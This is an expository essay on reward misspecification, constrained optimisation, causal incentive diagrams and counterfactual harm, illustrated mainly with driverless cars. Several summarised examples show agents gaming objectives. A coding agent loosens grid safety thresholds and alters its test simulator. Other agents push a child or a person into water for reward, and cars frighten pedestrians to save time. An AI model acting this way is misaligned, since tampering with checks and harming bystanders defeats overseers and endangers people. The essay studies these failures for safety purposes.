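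In a test on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm and a Seldonian algorithm each had to improve a rule for how much insulin to inject before meals. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The standard algorithm's reward penalised low blood sugar, but it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm changed the treatment only when statistical tests showed that the data supported the change. It never proposed a treatment that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, and it could safely improve the treatment with three to six months of data. So even a penalty that targets the right harm can fail if the algorithm relies on a noisy estimate of a treatment's effects.

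The guarantee holds only if the data come from the conditions in which the policy will operate. In the diabetes test, it also protected only against doing worse than the starting treatment. A car company would need a starting policy that was already acceptable, and far more data. Low blood sugar is common enough to measure its rate within months. But to show with 95% confidence that a car's collision risk is below one in a million per encounter, the car would have to get through about 3 million encounters without hitting anyone.

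### When no policy meets the limit

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the constraint. Suppose pedestrians occasionally run into the side of a waiting car, so even a car that always yields has a collision risk of two in a million. The car then cannot meet a limit of one in a million unless it stays off the road.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier in a Lagrangian method never settles. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* notes that the penalised cost then has no upper bound, because a larger multiplier always increases it. In the worked example, the multiplier λ would rise by at least 10,000 every round for as long as training lasted. Travel time would matter less and less, and the car would end up minimising collisions however much delay that caused. A multiplier that keeps rising is therefore a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet, although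 it can also mean that the car has not yet learned to drive well enough.

The other methods fail differently. A Seldonian algorithm of the kind used for diabetes keeps its initial policy, so it is only as safe as that policy. A filter that rejects every available action needs a fallback that the designer has chosen in advance, such as braking as hard as possible. With a fixed penalty, the agent can always choose an action, because the penalty ranks bad options as well as good ones, but nothing indicates when every option is unacceptable.

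A designer can also decide beforehand which rule the car should break when rules conflict. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which list a car's rules in order of priority without numerical weights. Planning software can then search for the action that breaks the fewest and least important rules. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by crossing a solid line. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings, the car should cross the line.

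## Outcomes the utility function leaves out

A car can stay within any limit on collisions and still frighten people. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road. The car can slow down early, which takes 2 seconds, or keep its speed and pass just behind her, which adds a one-in-a-billion risk of collision. If a collision loses 210 million points, the figure derived earlier for collisions that are fatal one time in ten, the added risk loses 0.21 points on average. The time saved is worth 2 points, so the optimal policy is to pass close behind her every time.

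If the principal considers a fright as bad as 30 seconds of delay, each close pass raises u by 1.79 points and lowers U by 28.21. The car would do the same to save a quarter of a second, because u gives fright a weight of zero and any net gain outweighs it. Knox and colleagues include missing attributes among their checks on a reward function because leaving out an outcome amounts to being indifferent to it. This indifference does harm only where protecting the pedestrian would use up something that u rewards, such as time.

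A less skilful car might treat her better. If its steering is poor and passing close adds a one in 10 million risk of a collision, the expected penalty is 21 points and the car slows down. She avoids the fright only because passing close also risks hitting her. As the car's control improves, that risk falls, and below about 1 in 105 million the car starts passing close. A larger collision penalty would lower that threshold, but a car with accurate enough control would still pass close.

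### Adding the missing term

The obvious remedy is to add a term for fright to the utility function. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of attribute that a driving utility might need, including effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The measures that regulators and companies use, such as miles per collision, cover only two of the eight. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a reward which penalises only collisions gives a near-collision the same score as safer driving. Many driving rewards include a term for comfort, but this usually measures the passengers' comfort, and nine of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed had no comfort term.

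*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) gives a simulated vehicle 40 points for getting past a crossing, minus half a point per second, and subtracts 30 if it fails to yield. Failing to yield therefore lowers the score as much as a minute's delay. The penalty depends on where the pedestrian is when the car comes within 5 metres of the crossing, so it does not discourage the car from driving fast up to that point and then braking hard. The braking reward in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to covering that case because it penalises speed in relation to distance from the pedestrian, as well as contact.

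Choosing the weight is harder. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), a simulated pedestrian loses 120 points if a vehicle hits it and 3 points if one comes within 3 metres without hitting it, so a near miss counts one fortieth as much as a collision. If a designer copied that ratio into a car with a collision penalty of 210 million, one near miss would count as much as 61 days of delay. The 3-point penalty helps make simulated pedestrians keep their distance, but it doesn't measure how bad a fright is. A penalty for closeness may also count some of the collision risk twice, since the collision penalty already covers it.

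Keeping a distance is only a means of not frightening people, so rewarding it is a form of shaping, and shaping can go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal worth M points, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the round trip takes 1,000 steps, reaching the goal earns about M/1,000 per step. If the designer also gives M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, as encouragement, the agent earns the most by staying there forever.

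### Incomplete objectives and capable agents

A designer who adds fright to the utility function will still have left out other outcomes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world whose attributes compete for limited resources. The principal wants more of every attribute, but the agent keeps increasing a proxy utility that includes only some of them. They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

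Their example is a system that recommends content. U is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, so U is 16, and the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement. U rises at first, so a designer who checked the results early would see only improvement. U reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5, but the proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are 0. U is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

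Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and some attribute that u leaves out must be able to fall very low. These conditions may not hold for fright at a crossing, since a pedestrian who stops walking there can't be frightened there any more. The general result also assumes that every improvement uses up the shared resource. If the car could reassure people without losing time, say with a light showing that it has seen them, the trade-off would disappear, but switching on the light would still not increase u.

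They suggest two solutions. The first is to forbid the agent to change the unmentioned attributes, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The agent must then avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and deciding which changes count as its effects requires a causal model. The second is for the principal to revise the proxy at intervals so that it always includes whatever matters most at the time. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast between revisions. If the agent might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome.

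In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how agents with a wrong reward behave as they become more capable. They varied the size of the agent's model, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, once agents passed a certain level of capability, their behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. The car that begins to pass close once its added risk falls below 1 in 105 million would be an example. Good behaviour from today's version of an agent is therefore weak evidence that a more capable version will behave well, and predicting where the threshold lies is a separate problem.

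### A definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues apply the argument to the extreme case of the perfect maximiser mentioned earlier. The environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy, and an outcome can be a whole future history. The true reward, r*, is between −1 and 1. Both r* and the proxy, r̂, depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist. The designer chooses the proxy before anyone knows which environment the agent will face.

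They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such a robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula.

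They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold, V†, which lies between V₀ and a baseline, b. The baseline is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case.

This use of "catastrophic" is broad. V₀ is the value of the best uninformed policy, so if V† is set equal to V₀, an agent that does slightly worse than that policy counts as catastrophic. For a car, V₀ is at least as high as the value of staying parked, even though an untrained car moving at speed is dangerous.

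Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could rule out either trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many other tricks for anyone to list in advance.

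### How much information a safe proxy needs

Their main result is a lower bound on how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's wishes. It depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent avoids catastrophe, and if the assumptions discussed below hold, then

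I(r*; r̂) ≥ D/p

where

D = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

I(r*; r̂), the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far V† is from b when both are treated as probabilities.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information about what the designer wants.

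That much information would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes, but it has to be information about preferences. When a person says which of two outcomes is better, the answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million answers. A large company could collect that many. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the designer would need 2.3 trillion answers, which is too many to collect.

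The reason for the bound is easiest to see in a toy case that Marklund and colleagues work through. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. With the numbers above, 1% of outcomes are safe, and the designer wants the agent to end up with a safe one at least half the time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000.
2. Draw one label at random. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, so each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable.
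3. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those with the drawn label.
4. The designer writes the proxy before the draw. It must therefore put a safe outcome at the top for about half of the million labels.
5. Raising the chance of a safe top outcome from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per label. Outcomes with different labels have nothing to do with each other, so the bits add up.

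Concentrating on some labels doesn't help, because D is a convex function of the chance of safety. The designer is in effect writing instructions for a million unrelated cities, though the car will drive in only one.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. With V† at 0.5, D grows by only half a bit each time b halves, so b would have to halve about 16 trillion times for D to reach a terabyte. That is conceivable if nearly all possible records of the future are meaningless noise, but an agent could learn to tell ordinary records from noise by observing the world, without the designer's help.

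### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. The assumption is plainly false for pedestrians, because someone who learns that frightening a person at one crossing is bad can infer that doing so at the next is also bad.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version. They divide outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The same bound holds, with the attainability of a group in place of that of an outcome. They then argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment where every outcome in a group has the same attainability, the group is no more attainable than any one of its members.

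This step looks like the weakest part of the argument. The histories in which the car stays parked differ in the weather, the traffic and much else, so each one is very unlikely to be attainable. But the car can stay parked whatever the weather, so the group as a whole has an attainability close to 1. If the principal values all these histories about equally, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. A proxy that rewards only staying parked could then be safe and take little information to specify, but it would be useless. A superhumanly capable agent might also still go to extremes to stop anyone towing the car. The theorem doesn't settle the harder question of how much information it takes to specify a proxy that is both safe and useful, because its threshold is never higher than V₀.

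The bound also requires an agent that maximises the proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything, and the paper leaves open when it is safe.

The result depends just as much on the objective being fixed. In the toy case, a designer who could see which label had been drawn would need a safe outcome only for that label, and the bound would again fall to 2.33 bits. In practice, a company can watch its cars in one city and correct u for the problems that arise there. This helps only if the mistakes are survivable and the agent doesn't resist the correction. The result also covers only rewards for outcomes, so it doesn't apply to rules about actions, such as a speed limit near crossings.

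The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble when an extremely capable agent pursues a fixed objective in a world where its designer can't generalise from one outcome to another. The main dispute is over how closely the real world fits that description. The theorem does not show that an ordinary driverless car will cause a catastrophe.

### Limiting optimisation pressure

Marklund and colleagues also show that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They start from a baseline, P₀, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then maximises

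λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from P₀).

λ is the optimisation pressure. At 0 the agent keeps to the baseline, and as λ grows it departs further from it. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each policy by e raised to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example, a car has three styles of driving. Cautious driving scores 0 on both the proxy and the true utility, and brisk driving scores 1 on both. Passing close behind pedestrians scores 3 on the proxy, because it saves the most time, but −20 on the true utility. The baseline drives cautiously half the time, passes close behind pedestrians 1 time in 100,000, and drives briskly the rest of the time.

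| λ | Share of close passing | Average proxy score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.09 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.60 | −5.40 |

Moderate pressure improves on the baseline because it mostly replaces cautious driving with brisk driving. Under stronger pressure, the exponential factor quickly makes close passing common. The proxy score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that score will not notice when results start to get worse.

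Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ do better than V₀, provided that some baseline policies are truly better than others. This guarantees that a suitable pair exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one, and the gain may be tiny. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, whereas the errors from an omitted attribute are systematic. For small λ, the true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true scores across the baseline policies. If the faster styles in the baseline are mostly the frightening ones, that covariance is negative and even a small λ lowers the true utility.

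Developers already limit optimisation pressure, for example by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. This lowers performance. In the example, a car that always drove briskly would score 1, but the best λ in the table gives only 0.86. The loss would be much greater for an agent built solely to find strategies that nobody had thought of.

### Learning the utility from people

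A designer can ask people to judge the car's behaviour and fit a utility function to their answers, instead of trying to list everything that matters. But Knox and colleagues note that such methods have traditionally learned only the weights on attributes the designer has already chosen, so the fitted function still omits whatever the designer left out. A neural network that learns from richer data could capture more of what matters, but there is no apparent way to check its result without already knowing U. The bound of Marklund and colleagues also applies to learned proxies.

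People's judgements may also differ from the principle the designer had in mind. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to choose between keeping its course, swerving left and swerving right when braking could no longer prevent a collision. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. In the utilitarian version of the task, a written codebook defined the correct action as the one that injured the fewest pedestrians.

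Two raters recruited from a college, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of the car's responses and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. The car's reward combined these scores, weighted at 0.7, with a hand-written safety reward, weighted at 0.3.

With human feedback, the car chose the correct action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained on the hand-written reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The gap is large, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Each scenario is worth 2.5 percentage points, so 90.3% can't be the score from a single pass through all 40.

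The car trained with feedback never swerved left, which was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the failure to the ratings, because the raters preferred the car to do nothing or sacrifice itself rather than steer harm towards someone else, even when steering would have injured fewer people. Psychologists use the term omission bias for the general tendency to judge harm more severely when it results from an action than from a failure to act.

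Omission bias can't be the whole explanation, because the car sometimes swerved right, which is as much an action as swerving left. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental features of a small set of ratings. Its scores levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling. This overfitting fits poorly with their conclusion that the car faithfully learned how people really make moral judgements. They acknowledge that, with only two raters, they can't distinguish a widespread bias from the views of two individuals.

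The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the codebook, which need not match U. If the principal thinks it is worse to steer into one person than to let two be hit, the ratings added a consideration that the casualty count left out, but if the principal wants the fewest injuries, they introduced an error. The training data doesn't show which the principal prefers.

More ratings of the same kind would probably do little to make the reward model account for the pedestrian's fright. The inputs that Mbrice and colleagues list include speeds, lane position and the number of pedestrians in each direction, but nothing about how people react to the car. A reward model can learn to account for fright only if the raters notice it and the data include something correlated with it, such as how fast the car approached and how close it came.

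## Causal models of harm and incentive

A collision is easier to define than a harm. A sensor can record contact between a car and a pedestrian, but whether the car harmed her also depends on what the car did and what would have happened otherwise. If she runs into the side of a car that has stopped to let her cross, a collision penalty lowers the car's score as much as if the car had run her down. If the car scares her into staying on the kerb, it avoids the penalty and arrives sooner.

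A designer can use causal models to identify which parts of the world an agent could benefit from influencing, and to define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One variable is the agent's decision, at least one is its utility, and the rest describe the world. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it acts.

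For a car approaching a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, the main arrows are:

- pedestrian's position → car's decision and collision
- car's decision → delay, collision and fright
- fright → pedestrian's choice to cross or wait
- pedestrian's choice → delay and collision
- delay and collision → u

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can affect its utility by way of X. Formally, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

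E[u(X_d) | o] ≠ E[u | o]

where o is what the agent observes. u(X_d) is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the agent's own decision. Suppose the optimal policy is to keep rolling forward, which makes the pedestrian wait and delays the car by 1 second. Had she reacted as she does to a car that yields, she would have stepped out, and the rolling car would have had to stop for 5 seconds. The score would have been −5 instead of −1, so the car has an incentive to control her choice.

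Everitt and colleagues prove that a designer can tell which incentives are possible from the diagram's arrows alone. A diagram with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. One such path at the crossing is decision → fright → pedestrian's choice → delay → u. The car may therefore gain by frightening people, although fright does not appear in u. Fright is a means of saving time here, whereas it was a by-product when the car passed close behind a woman who was already crossing.

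Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy takes a variable into account. If u depended only on delay, an optimal car in this diagram could ignore the pedestrian's position. A collision penalty makes her position relevant. The designer wants this incentive, and also wants the car to control whether it collides, so an incentive in a diagram does not necessarily indicate a problem.

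### What the arrows leave out

A diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one model with those arrows. The incentive may not exist in the real situation, and the arrows don't show its strength. If rolling forward makes one pedestrian in a thousand wait, and each wait saves the car 5 seconds, the average gain is 0.005 seconds. If nine in ten wait, the gain is 4.5 seconds. If rolling forward also adds a collision risk of 1 in 10 billion, the earlier penalty of 210 million points produces an average loss of 0.021 points, which is enough to deter the car in the first case but not in the second. The diagram is the same in both cases. If the designer added a fright penalty to u, the diagram would still admit an incentive to control fright, whether the car then gained by causing more fright or less.

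The definition assumes optimal policies. A trained car might never discover that intimidation works, or it might frighten people for no gain because it drives badly. The definition also excludes side effects. If there were no path from fright to u, a reader could not tell from the diagram that a car might pass close behind people.

The diagram can also be wrong. A designer who forgets the arrow from fright to the pedestrian's choice will conclude that the car has no incentive to frighten the pedestrian. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the causal relationships, though many follow from the design of the agent and its objective. They also acknowledge that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

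The most dependable result is therefore negative. If the diagram is right and no path runs through a variable, the agent can't gain by way of that variable, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. Designers can use this to remove an unwanted incentive by removing its path. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, so it may gain by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. The model must predict what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had had no influence.

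### Harm compared with a default action

Knowing what an agent has an incentive to influence does not settle what counts as harm. On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let w be the affected person's own utility, a the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The formula compares a with a default action, ā:

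h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, w(ā, x, y*) − w(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default could have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced each one, given what actually happened. The maximum ensures that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

Calculating P requires a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and random noise. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes. To find what would have happened under the default action, one infers the noise from the actual outcome, replaces the action taken with the default, and recalculates the outcome with the same noise.

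Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but the results per 1,000 patients differ in another way:

| | Survive | Die untreated but live with treatment | Live untreated but die with treatment |
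|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. In the model, the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering unaided, so half of the 200 people who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

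Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose a harm-averse objective:

v(a, x, y) = w(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

λ is the degree of harm aversion. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. With λ at 1, treatment 2 would score as well only if it killed no more than about 13% of patients and cured the rest.

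Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment to avoid market swings that it did not cause. A harm-averse assistant with λ above about 12 makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than doing nothing.

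A small degree of harm aversion may reduce performance only slightly. Richens and colleagues applied their objective to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the same model, a reduced dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's average effect by only 2%.

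### Objectives based only on actual outcomes

A designer could avoid counterfactuals by subtracting extra points for deaths after treatment 2, but this works only while treatment 2 is the one that kills people. Suppose conditions change, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the objective still favours treatment 1, which now kills 100 people in every 1,000 who would have lived untreated. Retraining doesn't help, because the survival rates haven't changed.

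Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. A factual objective, J(a, x, y), depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Ordinary rewards and typical reward models trained on human feedback are factual. An action is strictly harmful if another action gives the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

The theorem requires a default action and two alternatives in some circumstance. For any two of these three actions, the best outcome of each must be better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. This condition is mild, though it would fail if, for instance, a patient would rather die treated than survive untreated. If the condition holds, then for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions makes a strictly harmful action optimal. But the harm-averse objective never makes a strictly harmful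 action optimal, as long as λ is positive.

The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, not that it is likely, so a factual objective may work well for years on real roads. The guarantee for the harm-averse objective also assumes the agent has the correct causal model after the change. Whatever its objective, an agent that sees only survival rates can't detect when the two treatments swap effects. It would need other evidence, such as records of allergic reactions. Survival rates alone are compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. Richens and colleagues say one can calculate upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown.

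*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm using the AI's own internal model. A car that avoids the harm its model predicts could still terrify people if the model is wrong about what frightens them.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. They would judge treatments by expected utility alone. They also argue that counterfactual comparisons can go round in a circle, and give an invented example about tuberculosis:

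- Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the others keep a dormant infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the rest with an extremely drug-resistant infection.
- Weak antibiotics cure one patient in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. All three options average 3.5 when the six possible outcomes are scored from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure.

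The circle arises because the doctor counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. The harm-averse objective above avoids this because an agent with that objective leaves the default only if expected utility rises, so it can't return to where it began, even if each new treatment becomes the next default. But the problem could affect a simpler measure, the harm rate, which is the share of people for whom one action turns out worse than another, regardless of how much worse. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on this rate, though it also defines a measure of how much people lose.

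### Choosing the default

Suppose the woman loses 30 points from the fright when the car passes close behind her. Passing her this way does 30 points of harm if the default is to slow down, but none if the default is to keep its speed, because the car is then taking the default action. If the default is for the car not to be on the road, even a waiting car harms a pedestrian who runs into it. If the default is to yield, a car that always yields does no harm, so it would satisfy any limit on harm, although it could not meet the earlier limit on collisions.

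Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question being asked about harm, and they give no general method for choosing it. If a doctor neglects to give a standard treatment, they would compare the outcome with what would have happened if the doctor had given it. If a passer-by has no duty to treat the patient, they would use doing nothing as the default.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if her utility ends up below that level and if choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative, and they can hold some other facts as they actually were.

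This matters when one danger prevents another. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian a moment before a second car would have done so. Without the first car she would still have been hit, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the second car did not hit her, and conclude that the first car harmed her. Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with a version of their formula that leaves out the first car's effect on the second. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the modeller too much freedom without a principled rule about which effects to leave out.

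They apply their own definition to a driverless car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead. The car would hit the vehicle within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, officially needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him less severely than the crash would have. If Bob's default is to be uninjured, the car harmed him. It did not *strictly* harm him if the only alternative was to do nothing, because that would have been worse. Bob says he could have steered round the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle their argument.

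Each team has counterexamples to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline, and that anyone asking about the drug's own effects should compare it with no treatment. They also object that the numerical version of Beckers and colleagues' account compares an action with every alternative, so by that measure treatment 1 harms patients whom treatment 2 would have saved, even though treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment.

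For training a car, the formula of Richens and colleagues seems more practical because it gives each action a graded score and can handle continuous quantities such as speed. The rival definition requires searching through alternatives and facts to hold fixed, which is feasible only in small models. It may be better suited to deciding who was responsible after an accident. Both definitions require someone to decide first what treatment a pedestrian is entitled to expect from a car.

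Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, showed that an agent can learn from a causal test of this kind in a very small model. A camper gets 10 points for a safe campsite or 20 for an easier but unsafe one, where the campfire will burn down the forest. The camper loses 100 points if the forest burns, and an arsonist will burn it down whichever site the camper chooses. An ordinary learner therefore scores −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, so it learns to camp unsafely. Herlau's method applies the penalty only to the extent that the agent was to blame for an actual cause of the fire. Safe camping then scores 10, and unsafe camping scores −80 if the agent takes full blame. The designer has to supply the causal diagram.

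### Rewards for rescuing people

*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that earns 0.5 points for rescuing a child and loses 0.2 when the child is in the water. The robot scores 0 if it does nothing and 0.3 if it pushes the child in and then rescues her, so a robot confident of its rescue skills will push her in. A causal influence diagram would show the danger as a path from the robot's decision, through the child being in the water, to the reward for rescue.

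Yun and colleagues look for better ways to combine the scores of successive states. Suppose the child is already in the water when the robot arrives. If the robot's score is the average over states, it gets 0.15 whether it rescues her once or then pushes her back in and rescues her again. Another rule counts only the bad states after the first one. Pushing her back in then lowers the score to −0.1, but the original rescue adds nothing to the score.

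None of their three rules has all the properties they consider desirable, because two of the properties contradict each other. One requires a sequence with a single state to score 0, and the other requires it to score that state's utility.

One solution is to subtract counterfactual harm. If being pushed in and rescued is 0.2 worse for the child than staying dry, the robot scores 0.3 − 0.2λ for pushing her in and rescuing her, and it stops doing so once λ exceeds 1.5. It may be simpler to reduce the reward for a rescue to 0.2, the amount the robot loses when she is in the water. Pushing and rescuing would then score 0, and any positive λ would make it worse than doing nothing. The robot would still gain by rescuing a child who had fallen in by accident.

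### Ignoring the path through a person

Designers can also remove the incentive to use people without putting a price on what happens to them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. They call these delicate. The agent chooses its action a to maximise

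E[u(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the delicate part of the world as it would have been under a default action. In calculating its score, the agent ignores any effect of its own action on Z.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its score as though the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

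But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the cleared path. They consider this desirable in many cases because the agent adapts to events it didn't deliberately cause. However, the objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

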